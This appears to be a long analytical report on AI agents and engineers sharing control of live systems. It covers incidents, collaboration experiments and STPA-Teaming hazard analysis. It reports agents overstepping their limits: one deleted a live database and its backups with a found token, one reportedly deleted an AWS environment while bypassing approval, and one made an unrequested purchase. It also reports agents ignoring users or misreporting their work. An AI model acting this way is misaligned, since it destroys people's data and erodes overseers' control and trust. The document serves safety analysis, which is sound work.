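At PocketOS, a software company, an agent from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, was doing a routine job in a test system. It found an access token for Railway, the service that hosted PocketOS's data. Somebody had issued the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to destroy live data, and nothing on it showed this. In about nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the live database and every backup stored with it.

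The task gave the agent no authority over the live system, but the people involved were wrong about what the token could do. The deletion finished too quickly for anyone to stop it, even an engineer reading every line on the screen. Most incidents in Wang and colleagues' category for problems that people see too late to stop have this form, and 54 of the category's 60 incidents occurred at high autonomy.

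The fourth case is disputed. Part of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, failed for about thirteen hours in December 2025. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make certain changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon never published its internal report on the cause. Wang and colleagues, citing a repository entry, add that the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system.

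Amazon rejected much of this. It attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the failure affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the newspaper's report of a second event "entirely false". After the disruption, it began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. In a separate statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said only one had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI.

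The two accounts of the December failure are more compatible than their tone suggests. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, so Amazon has a point that the role was dangerous with or without AI. But a role only determines what its holder can do, and someone or something still had to choose to delete the environment. Amazon blames the access controls in its statement and gives no other account of who or what made that choice.

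Neither account establishes whether two people already had to approve such changes, which leaves open whether anybody's authority was unclear. If two people did have to approve them, the agent broke a clear rule, because the software treated it as the engineer. If the rule became mandatory only later, the engineer may have been allowed to make the change alone, and quite possibly nobody had considered whether that permission extended to an agent working under the engineer's name. Google addresses this problem by giving agents their own identities and never a developer's standing credentials.

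An older case from Australia is often described, for example by Wang and colleagues, as a bot that kept sending out technicians despite staff's attempts to stop it. The only detailed account, AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), tells it differently. Its author claims to have seen the events up close but doesn't name the company, a telecommunications firm that began using the bot in 2018. The bot received every fault report and tried to repair the fault remotely. If that failed, it assumed that a technician had to visit. If neither applied, it passed the case to a human operator.

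The staff found that the bot was sending out far too many technicians, but they couldn't switch it off. It could only handle all of the reports or none, and the company had already let go of the people who could have handled them instead. The bot had not ignored any commands, but the company had given up the ability to stop it while keeping the authority to do so. Correcting the bot while it ran took more than a year, and the author puts the waste at about 11 million dollars.

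This bot chose among three fixed actions, so it was hardly an AI agent in the sense used for the shop. The operators would have decided some cases better, but the bot did not recognise those cases as difficult, so it did not send them to the operators. An agent that wakes the engineer only when it judges that it needs her has the same weakness.

Authority really was unclear in a much smaller incident. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs near his home, and it bought a dozen through a delivery service, charging his card about 31 dollars. He hadn't forbidden a purchase, and someone who asks an assistant to "find" something may want the assistant to get it. Similarly, in the shop, "sort out the database" could mean diagnosing the problem or restarting the database. This kind of unclear authority is probably the most common, since the largest category in Wang and colleagues'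 table is agents going beyond what the person thought they had delegated. Few such cases attract attention unless the result is expensive or funny.

### Older automation

Engineers had trouble with automatic controllers long before they had AI agents. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes a study of automation's role in software failures, based on the VOID, a public collection of companies' reports on such failures. The VOID team searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated" and "load balancer", which gave 459 reports, and narrowed these to 189. They coded each report for whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it.

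Automation often did more than one of these in a single incident. The VOID (2024) gives examples of automation making incidents worse, including programs that repeat failed requests until they overload a system, and automation that interferes with the logs engineers need. People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents. The Reddit outage, in which the package manager switched the autoscaler back on, is typical.

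The 75 percent comes from incident reports, so it doesn't measure how often automation fails. When an autoscaler adds servers and the fault disappears, nobody writes a report, so the collection includes only cases where automation wasn't enough. The study also predates the agents that companies now put on call, and most of the automation in it followed fixed rules. It is still good evidence that people repairing a system often have to deal with its automation too, and it fits Bainbridge's argument that the harder cases fall to the human operator.

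### Why collisions rarely become public

Hardly any public reports from the second half of 2026 describe a person and an AI agent changing the same live system at once. The most prominent incident of that period was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. But those agents had no authority over the systems they broke into and shared no task with the people who ran them.

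The closest match is an incident described in Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, in which an AI-written database query overloaded the company's databases. The on-call engineers reversed recent changes and restarted the affected machines, while an AI assistant, which Grafana Labs sells, tested several explanations in the background and correctly identified the part of the software responsible. The assistant only read data, so it couldn't undo anything the engineers did. At worst, their restarts could have confused its evidence.

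Other accounts are hypothetical. Bird (2026), writing for PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers, imagines a night in 2027 when an agent fails to repair a fault and an engineer has to take over. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* discusses what a purchasing agent would have done when the connection returned after the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, which Microsoft said was not an AI-agent incident. The agent could have bought everything twice if it had repeated its unfinished orders, and staff who had meanwhile ordered by telephone would have added to the duplication. Hamilton City Council in New Zealand guarded against a similar uncertainty, though no agents were involved. It kept its online services closed for the weekend after Microsoft had begun restoring its own, then reopened them one at a time after checks.

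One explanation for the lack of published reports is that such collisions are still rare. If most agents in operations only read data or wait for approval, they rarely have a chance to collide with anyone. Products that respond to alarms and make repairs are new, and a company that bought one in November would have had little time to publish a report on what went wrong.

But there are also good reasons to expect collisions to go unreported. Many would do little visible harm. A server count that swings between six and fourteen for ten minutes on a quiet weekday costs the shop almost nothing, and the engineer who ends it by switching off the agent has no outage to write about. Safety researchers call this a near miss. According to InfoQ, an earlier VOID report found that companies rarely publish near misses, partly because they are harder to detect.

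A collision between an engineer and an agent can also leave no error behind, with each log showing a sensible command. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this problem among groups of agents that manage different services, where every log looks rational and the conditions behind each decision may no longer exist by the time anybody investigates. The problem should be at least as serious between a person and an agent, because the person's reasons may not be in any log. An investigator would have to compare the two logs to find the collision, and would do so only after suspecting one.

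A failure is recorded as a problem between people and agents only if someone classifies it that way. Amazon classified the December failure as user error and attributed it to a wrongly configured role. Where nobody has decided which team owns the agent, it may also be unclear who should write the report. Most companies keep such reports private. ResolveAI gives this privacy as a reason why general AI models know little about repairing live systems, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a specialised model.

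Even if somebody reported a collision, it wouldn't be easy to find in the two public repositories. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask at any point, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. Adding these details would help, but an investigator would also need to know what changes the person was making at the time.

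## Do people and agents do better together than apart?

In an experiment, researchers can record what both the person and the agent change, which incident reports rarely do. They can also give the same tasks to the person alone, the agent alone, and the two together. If only speed and success matter, a peer arrangement is worth having when the pair does better than either one alone. If the pair doesn't, whichever does better alone should do the job. Most studies leave out one of the three conditions.

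### Systems built for sharing a task

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension in which an agent displays its next step and carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, take some steps herself and then let it continue with a record of what she did. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) puts a person and an agent in a shared workspace where neither has to wait for a turn, and software notifies each of them when the other changes something. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) browses websites, runs code and edits files. Its user can rewrite the plan or take over the browser, and it asks for approval before risky actions.

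The results below are for agents built on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| System | Tasks and users | Success | The person's part | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot | 27 web tasks; three of the researchers | Together 95%, person alone 89%, agent alone 48% | 15.2% of all steps | No count of failures; the person stepped in 0.73 times per task |
| Collaborative Gym | Travel plans, literature reviews, data analysis; 99 people | The pair's result beat the agent's in 86%, 66% and 74% of cases; no test of the person alone | 21–32% of the person's own actions changed the workspace; the rest were messages or waiting | Communication failures in 65% of sessions, poor awareness of the situation in 40% |
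| Magentic-UI | 162 research questions; a language model played the user | Agent alone 30.3%; with help 42.6% or 51.9% | The agent asked for help in 4.3% or 10% of tasks | No count; in a separate study, three of 12 people said it did not take up their changes to the plan |

Only the CowPilot test includes all three arrangements. The pair's lead over the person alone was less than two tasks out of 27, and the users had built the tool themselves, so this result is weak evidence that the pair succeeds more often. The evidence that the agent saves the person effort is stronger, since the person took 9.9 steps per task alone and 1.1 with the agent. But that count leaves out the effort of following the agent's six or so steps, ready to object within five seconds. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the pair succeeded in 81 percent of tasks, fewer than the person alone, and the person took nearly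 half of the steps.

The win rates in Collaborative Gym partly reflect what the agent knew. Working alone, it had only the initial request, whereas a user could tell it as it worked which cities she liked. Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with a language model simulating the user and a limit of 30 steps. In travel planning, the GPT-4o agent finished 87 percent of plans alone and 74 percent with the simulated user, but the plans it finished with the simulated user were better (0.67 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). If an unfinished plan scores zero, the agent does slightly better alone, at 0.52 against 0.49. By the same calculation, collaboration does very slightly worse in data analysis and clearly better in literature reviews. The real users made sure that every task was finished.

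Many of the communication failures would matter in an outage. Some agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, or summarised their work inaccurately. In the simulated sessions, agents ignored the user's messages in 46 percent of cases. The shop's engineer would least want the agent to ignore a message like "leave the database to me".

Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts try Collaborative Gym with and without enforced turns, and 70 percent preferred it without them. Simultaneous edits to a travel plan are easy to correct, but simultaneous edits to a table of customers' orders may not be.

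The gain in Magentic-UI is the hardest to interpret because no human took part in that test. The simulated user was either a stronger model or a model with a human-written plan for answering the question. It also supplied the final answer when the agent produced none, which the user with the plan did in 18 percent of tasks. This shows that a little help from a better-informed partner can improve results a lot, but a real person may not be better informed, or may not use what she knows. In the separate study, one of the 12 people noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

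### Why most earlier experiments tested advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On average, combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that shortfall would be 2.3 points.

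The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the two together outperformed either (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people recognised birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

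In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. That resembles the operator role in Feng and colleagues' scheme, in which the agent suggests and the user decides. The AI changed nothing itself, so it could not undo or duplicate the person's work. The loss of 0.23 therefore mostly measures how well people use advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those showed a small gain (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

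Later findings are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, reports that the 2024 analysis shows no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 newer papers, all on generative AI, found that combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This suggests that the loss isn't disappearing as AI improves, though the second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone.

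Combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better than other combinations. This finding is the most relevant to the shop because it supports giving the engineer the database and the agent the servers, rather than letting both work on everything. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link as an idea to test. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

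### Studies with engineers and security analysts

The strongest experiment with professionals, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts judge emails that users have reported as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate. The agent moved likely threats up the queue and explained its verdicts. Analysts then spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve what the agent had labelled malicious.

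Bono works for Microsoft, and "up to" refers to the best case, but random assignment makes this better evidence than most. It doesn't support a peer arrangement, though, because the agent did the sorting and the analyst made the judgments. They had little to coordinate, which may account for much of the benefit.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (November 2026) studied eight on-call engineers who worked for eight weeks as usual and then for eight weeks with an agent. The agent responded to every incident and proposed changes to the runbook, the team's written repair instructions. The researchers told the engineers that they remained the decision-makers. Because the engineers took turns by the week, each would have been on call for about one week in each phase, and one bad week could distort the comparison. No separate team worked without the agent during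 the second phase, so a change in the system itself could look like an effect of the agent.

Two other studies don't compare people and agents working together with either working alone. *ARGUS* (2026) reports scores for an agent's explanations of faults that researchers deliberately caused in a test system, and interviews with six on-call engineers about the agent's usefulness. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked as security analysts, built an agent that investigates alerts, and observed how colleagues used it over four months. A human analyst still had to close each case and take responsibility for it. We therefore have no controlled measurement of how well an engineer and an agent perform when both can change a live system during an outage.

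### What it costs to keep each other informed

The closest measurement of how much sharing control hurts performance comes from simulated customer support at a telephone company. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an agent controlled the customer's account, where it could switch on roaming, for example. The customer, played by the model GPT-4.1, controlled the phone's own settings, such as airplane mode. In a second version, the agent controlled both. The success rate was lower with shared control than with full agent control, by 18 percentage points when the agent ran on GPT-4.1 and by 25 points when it ran on o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

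The agent and the simulated customer acted one at a time, and neither could touch the other's controls, so they could not overwrite each other's changes. The agent still succeeded less often than one that controlled everything, partly because it had to find out what was happening on the customer's phone and talk the customer through the repair. The agent that controlled everything also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, which explains part of the gap. The simulated customer also made mistakes that ruined the task in 6 percent of the conversations that Barres and colleagues checked.

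In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of language models also did worse than a single model on problems that one model could solve alone. The paper traces the loss to four activities: establishing what both know, asking for missing information, combining answers, and repeating reasoning the partner had already done. An engineer and an agent probably lose time on the same activities, but we can't infer how much from the results for pairs of models.

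In the shop, suppose the engineer makes twelve changes during an outage and takes half a minute to describe each one to the agent. The agent makes eight changes, and she takes half a minute to read about each. She spends ten minutes in total on these updates. If the agent saves her fifteen minutes of repair work, they finish five minutes sooner than she would have alone, but if it saves her eight, they finish two minutes later.

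She could skip some of the messages. Each one takes half a minute, and a collision might waste twenty minutes, for instance if the agent restarts a database she has deliberately stopped. Skipping a message is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it would have prevented a collision is below 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5 percent. She can skip telling the agent that she has reopened a log file, but not that she has stopped the database. Making this judgement for every command during an outage is also work. If software reported her commands to the agent automatically, she would save six of the ten minutes and would not have to decide which commands to report.

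The agent's skill also affects how much work it takes to keep track of what it does. *SREGym* (2026) tests how well agents repair faults in running systems without human help. One agent, Stratus, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, made an average of 1.88 repair attempts when it had diagnosed the fault correctly and 3.82 when it had not. An engineer working beside it would have about twice as many attempts to keep track of when the agent was wrong about the cause.

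### What changes as agents improve

The better an agent is, the more time it saves an engineer and the less it needs her help. Suppose she and the agent would each take 40 minutes to end an outage alone. Suppose also that the work divides perfectly between them and, pessimistically, that neither repairs anything during the ten minutes they spend keeping each other informed. Together they need 20 minutes for the repair and ten for coordination, which is ten minutes less than either would take alone.

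| Agent alone | Both, without coordination | Both, with coordination | Better of the two alone | Gain from working together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | 30 min | 40 min | 40 min | 0 |
| 60 min | 24 min | 34 min | 40 min | 6 min |
| 40 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | 10 min |
| 20 min | 13 min | 23 min | 20 min | −3 min |
| 10 min | 8 min | 18 min | 10 min | −8 min |

Working together saves the most time when the engineer and the agent are about equally fast. If the agent alone needs less than about 26 minutes, the engineer's help slows the repair down. If automatic reporting cut coordination to four minutes, working together would save about three minutes with the 20-minute agent but add two with the 10-minute one.

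The table assumes that the engineer and the agent could each do every part of the job. An agent that can't telephone the payments company, or hasn't been told that a discount email goes out at nine, needs the engineer however fast it works. The table also assumes that the agent succeeds. In *SREGym*, agents that had correctly identified the fault still failed to repair it in 11 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the agent. A company may reasonably accept a repair that takes eight minutes longer if the engineer catches some of those failures, but she can check the agent's work without making changes of her own.

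More capable agents may also become better at deciding when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a model and a human partner each moved a figure through a maze, and the model could act, direct its partner or leave the decision to the partner. Three of the models solved almost every maze alone, while a fourth, Command R, solved 22 percent. The models that did better alone were more selective about involving their partner, doing so when the route made it useful. But the models saw the whole maze, while the human saw only the nearby part. In the shop, the engineer often has information the agent lacks, and an agent can't tell when to ask about something it doesn't know exists.

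The scores for agents working alone are the results most likely to be out of date. The agent in Magentic-UI answered 30 percent of its questions without help. By July 2025, when Mozannar and colleagues published that figure, the best system on another part of the same set of questions had already reached 80 percent, and people score about 92. Help raised the Magentic-UI agent's score by almost 22 points, but it couldn't add that much to a score of 80. CowPilot's agent scored 48 percent alone using GPT-4o, so a current agent might well match the person without her help, and the advantage of working together could shrink or vanish on those tasks.

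The failure counts in Collaborative Gym come from the same model, and newer models may ignore fewer messages. The estimate that the engineer needs half a minute to read about each change will probably stay accurate for longer, because better models don't make people read faster. If an agent made thirty changes in the time it used to take to make eight, she would spend fifteen minutes reading about them instead of four, unless she skipped most of them.

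## How can an unsafe division of authority be found before deployment?

An engineer who can't read roughly thirty changes during an outage can still find out beforehand which of them would be dangerous combined with her own. Before the agent gets its login, somebody has to list what she and the agent can each do to the shop and ask what happens if they do those things together. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this kind of work, and Kopeikin's thesis extends it to teams.

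### The four steps of STPA

Older hazard analyses mostly divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the results. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this overlooks accidents in which every part did its job. They describe a Navy pilot who, on a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so his aircraft's software chose a missile in a better position, which was live. The pilot had followed his orders and the software had worked as designed, but apparently nobody knew that it could make that substitution.

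An STPA analyst looks for inadequate control as well as broken parts. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, the hazards (system states that could lead to those losses) and the system boundary. Suppose the shop runs in two data centres. Region A serves all the customers, and region B is a standby with its own copy of the database. One possible loss is that customers' orders disappear, and one hazard is that a region whose database isn't working is serving customers.

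The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can act on what and what feedback they get. In the shop, arrows run from both the engineer and the agent to the routing and the databases, and measurements run back to both of them. Another arrow runs from the platform team to the agent's settings.

In the third step, the analyst checks, for each action in the diagram, whether a controller could fail to take it when it is needed, cause harm by taking it, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The analyst records the controller, the action, the context that makes it dangerous and the hazard. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, the operator of a fleet of drones approves a plan too late for it to serve the mission.

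The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. In the drone example, the fleet's controller revises its proposal so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. The shop's engineer would have the same problem if she needed two minutes to read a repair plan and the agent rewrote it every minute.

Thomas (2024) suggests in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* that this last step begin by asking whether the controller had correct information. Suppose the agent sends customers to region B while the database there is offline. If its measurements showed that the database was offline, the problem is how the agent makes decisions. If they showed that it was running, better instructions for the agent won't help.

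### Two sensible rules that fail together

An analyst who examined the agent and the engineer separately would probably conclude that the agent must check that region B's database is running before it sends customers there, and that the engineer must check that region B has no customers before she takes its database offline. Both rules are sensible, but the agent and the engineer can follow them and still bring down the shop. At 21:14:00 the agent finds the database running and starts to move the customers. Five seconds later the engineer finds no customers in region B and takes the database offline to repair it. By 21:16 every customer is in region B, where the database is offline.

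A careful analyst could foresee this with ordinary STPA, because the context of an action can include what the other controller is doing. But the four steps don't prompt analysts to look for it, and Kopeikin and colleagues argue that STPA needs more guidance on collaboration. Kopeikin's extension, STPA-Teaming, has analysts add ways of collaborating to the diagram in the second step, search for unsafe combinations of actions in the third, and look for causes in the collaboration in the fourth.

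### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

Kopeikin uses nine dynamics to describe how controllers work together. Of these, shared authority, transfer of authority and cognitive alignment most directly concern who may do what.

Authority is shared when two or more controllers have the right to take the same action during the same period, even if they never act at the same moment. The engineer and the agent share authority over routing if either may move customers without the other's agreement. The engineer then can't assume that customers will stay in region A just because she hasn't moved them.

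In a handoff of authority, one controller loses the right to take an action and another gains it. The analyst has to ask what each controller may do before, during and after the handoff, and whether the two would agree on the answer. If an engineer writes "I'm taking the database" and means the one in region B, but the agent records a takeover of the one in region A, both will think the handoff succeeded.

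Cognitive alignment means that the controllers' process models agree on whatever their actions depend on, including the state of the system, what each controller is doing and plans to do, and who is allowed to do what. The controllers don't need to know all the same things. Aligned models can still be inaccurate, for example if both controllers rely on a screen that wrongly shows region B's database as running.

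The other six dynamics also occur in the shop.

| Dynamic | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | The engineer and the agent tell each other directly what they are about to do |
| Mutually closing control loops | The agent moves the customers, and the engineer telephones the payments company and reports whether payments work again |
| Dynamic authority | The agent may move customers only while an alarm is active |
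| Dynamic hierarchy | During a serious outage, the incident commander directs an agent that normally takes its instructions from the platform team |
| Dynamic membership | A second engineer joins, or the agent reaches its spending limit and stops |
| Dynamic connectivity | The chat service that carries the engineer's messages to the agent goes down with the shop |

Kopeikin and colleagues also classify how controllers exchange information. Controllers may send messages, only observe each other, or have to predict what the other will do. Some are designed together, while others "meet in the field". An on-call engineer and an agent bought from another company usually meet in the field, so their alignment depends on the channel someone sets up between them.

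### Sixteen combinations

An unsafe combination of control actions is a set of actions by several controllers that are dangerous together, even if each is acceptable alone. To find such combinations, the analyst lists every way the controllers could take or not take each action. In the shop, the engineer and the agent can each send all customers to region B ("traffic") and take region B's database offline ("database"). Each has four options (neither action, traffic only, database only, or both), which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

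The grid shows what happens if region A is working and the actions are in effect at the same time.

| | Agent: neither | Agent: traffic | Agent: database | Agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer: neither** | Safe | Safe | Safe | Shop down |
| **Engineer: traffic** | Safe | Safe | Shop down (split) | Shop down |
| **Engineer: database** | Safe | Shop down (split) | Safe | Shop down |
| **Engineer: both** | Shop down | Shop down | Shop down | Shop down |

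In nine of the sixteen combinations, the controllers between them move the customers and take the database offline. In seven of those nine, at least one controller does both, so an analyst who examined that controller alone could find the danger. In the two marked "split", each controller takes only one of the actions, which would be safe if the other controller did nothing.

Which combinations are safe depends on the context, so the analyst has to repeat the grid for other situations. If region A has failed, the customers must go to region B. The nine dangerous combinations are still dangerous, and so are the four gaps, in which nobody moves the customers. That leaves only three safe combinations, in which the engineer, the agent or both move the customers and nobody touches the database.

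### Eight orderings

The grid leaves out timing. Moving the customers and taking the database offline on the same evening is safe if one action ends before the other begins. Kopeikin's method therefore also compares when the two actions start and end when each controller takes one. The engineer may move the customers and the agent take the database offline, or the reverse. In each case, the start or end of the engineer's action can come before the start or end of the agent's, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings.

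| The engineer does this first | Then the agent does this | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Sends customers to B | Takes the database offline | The customers are still in B |
| Sends customers to B | Brings the database back | The database was offline when they arrived |
| Returns customers to A | Takes the database offline | Region A can't serve them |
| Returns customers to A | Brings the database back | Region A can't serve them |
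| Takes the database offline | Sends customers to B | The database is still offline |
| Takes the database offline | Returns customers to A | The customers were in B when it went offline |
| Brings the database back | Sends customers to B | The database hasn't yet copied the orders it missed |
| Brings the database back | Returns customers to A | Customers used the database before it had copied the orders it missed |

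The collision is avoided only if the customers leave region B before its database goes offline or arrive after it is back. The table also shows that a database can be running and still lack the last hour's orders, a hazard that the grid does not show.

The analyst also has to decide when an action ends. A routing command may finish in a second, while customers keep arriving at region B for several minutes because their browsers remember its address. The return to region A is therefore complete only when the last customer has left region B. An engineer who takes the database offline as soon as the command finishes will cut off some of them.

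### From causes to design rules

To explain an unsafe combination, the analyst first considers what could have led each controller to act, then looks for flaws within each controller, flaws in their collaboration, and finally other causes such as slow feedback. For the split combination in which the agent moves the customers while the engineer takes the database offline, the analyst could produce the following list.

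| Cause | Where it lies | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's test of region B only checks whether the servers respond | The agent's process model | Region B counts as ready only if its database is running and has all recent orders |
| The engineer thinks of region B as idle because it has been idle for months | The engineer's process model | Software refuses to take the database offline while customers are in region B or on their way |
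| Each checks before the other's action takes effect | Shared authority | Whoever acts on region B reserves it first |
| "I'm taking the database" means a different database to each | Transfer of authority, cognitive alignment | A takeover names the exact database |
| The count of customers on the engineer's screen is two minutes old | Feedback | Software checks the current count when she gives the command |

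The rules should be analyzed too, because a remedy can create a new gap. Suppose region A fails while the engineer has region B reserved. The agent can't move customers there, and the engineer may not know that they need to move. The agent should then queue the customers and call her, so that she can bring the database back first.

Changing who may do what doesn't always remove the danger. If only the agent may move customers and only the engineer may touch the databases, the sixteen combinations shrink to four, but the shop still goes down in the one where both act. Dividing the work this way prevents the agent and the engineer from duplicating each other's actions, but not from taking actions that conflict.

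If only the engineer may move customers to region B and take its database offline, authority is no longer split, but nobody can move the customers while she sleeps. A better arrangement gives one controller at a time authority over the whole region, enforced by a lock. The holder may take either action and the other controller may take neither. Then the two controllers can't each take one action, and the agent can still work at night. The holder could take both actions itself, so the software should also refuse the second one.

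### More actions and more controllers

With *n* controllers and *m* actions there are 2^(*n* × *m*) combinations, so two controllers with ten actions have 1,048,576. Adding an autoscaler as a third controller that could take the same ten actions would raise the number to about a billion.

Kopeikin's algorithm manages this growth through abstraction, leaving out detail at first, and automates part of the search. In the shop, an analyst could begin by treating the engineer and the agent as one team and asking only whether somebody takes each action. That reduces the sixteen combinations to four, and only the one in which somebody moves the customers and somebody takes the database offline is dangerous while region A works. The analyst then expands that combination into its nine versions, which specify who takes each action. For ten actions, the first pass has 1,024 combinations instead of about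 a million.

A program can list the combinations of actions, but someone who knows the shop still has to judge which are dangerous. With ten actions, checking only pairs would leave 45 combinations to judge, but it would miss any danger that needs three actions at once.

### What analysts have found

Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe control that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a new search with more detailed guidance will usually find something new. The comparison also doesn't show how likely the added causes were to lead to an accident. In another early application, Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) used STPA-Teaming on a design for aircraft that communicate by laser and found that poor coordination, as well as failed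 parts, could break the connection.

Analysts have also begun to apply STPA and related methods to AI agents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined an AI coding agent inside an imagined developer of advanced AI models, reconstructed from public documents. They began with STECA, a method for finding gaps in an early description of a system. They found four actions that nobody was named to carry out, including pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent. The documents named somebody who could widen the agent's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that real companies may have such people without saying so publicly.

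The shop's managers could do the same check on their own documents before anyone counts combinations. For each action the agent may take, they would see whether the documents name who may stop it and who may reverse it.

### Other ways to search

STPA-Teaming is one of several attempts to analyse controllers together. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), an MIT thesis, compared the unsafe actions of three driver-assistance systems and found conflicts that would have kept them from working together on the road.

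*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) starts from coordination between decision-makers who depend on each other. Its method, STPA-Coordination, describes four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. An analyst using it on the shop would ask, for example, whether the engineer can predict when the agent will move customers. This approach may be more practical than starting from a list of actions when the list is long, but it makes a particular collision easier to overlook.

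Johnson tested the method on plans to fly drones alongside other military and civil aircraft, and applied an accident-investigation version to a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile battery fired on friendly forces. Johnson's analyses found coordination problems that were not in the official ones and led to further recommendations.

Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied Johnson's method to a five-day course in which operators learn to control up to three drones at a time. The operators switch between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) report that operators sometimes misread whether a command came from somebody with authority over them or from a peer, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks. The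 researchers recommend that the screen show who has command authority. They had seen coordination problems on the course before they applied the method, so the study doesn't show that the method would have predicted them.

Failure-mode analysis, an older approach, examines how each part of a system could fail. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) adapts it to the points where a person and a machine interact. The analyst diagrams what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, marks every point where one passes something to the other, lists the ways that exchange could fail, and traces the causes and effects of each failure.

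One example is an invented AI system that recommends a landing order for aircraft to air traffic controllers. The recommendation might change too often or take too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly faces these problems may start to ignore the system or follow its advice without understanding it.

Larwood and colleagues' questions suit AI models better than STPA's generic ones. One is how consistent the output is when the same input is repeated. In the shop, an agent might move the customers after an alarm on Monday and leave them where they are after an identical alarm on Tuesday, which makes the agent harder for the engineer to predict.

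But in the air traffic example, the AI only recommends and the controller decides. The agent and the engineer exchange nothing when they collide over region B, so an analyst who marks only their exchanges will miss the collision unless the drawing also shows region B as something they both act on. Failure-mode analysis therefore works best for the agent's messages and proposals, and the search for combinations works better for what the agent and the engineer do directly to the shop.

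### An agent that can run any command

Counting combinations requires a list of actions, and there is no such list for an agent that can write and run its own commands. For example, such an agent can take region B's database offline by stopping the database, cutting its network connection, filling its disk or deleting the files it needs.

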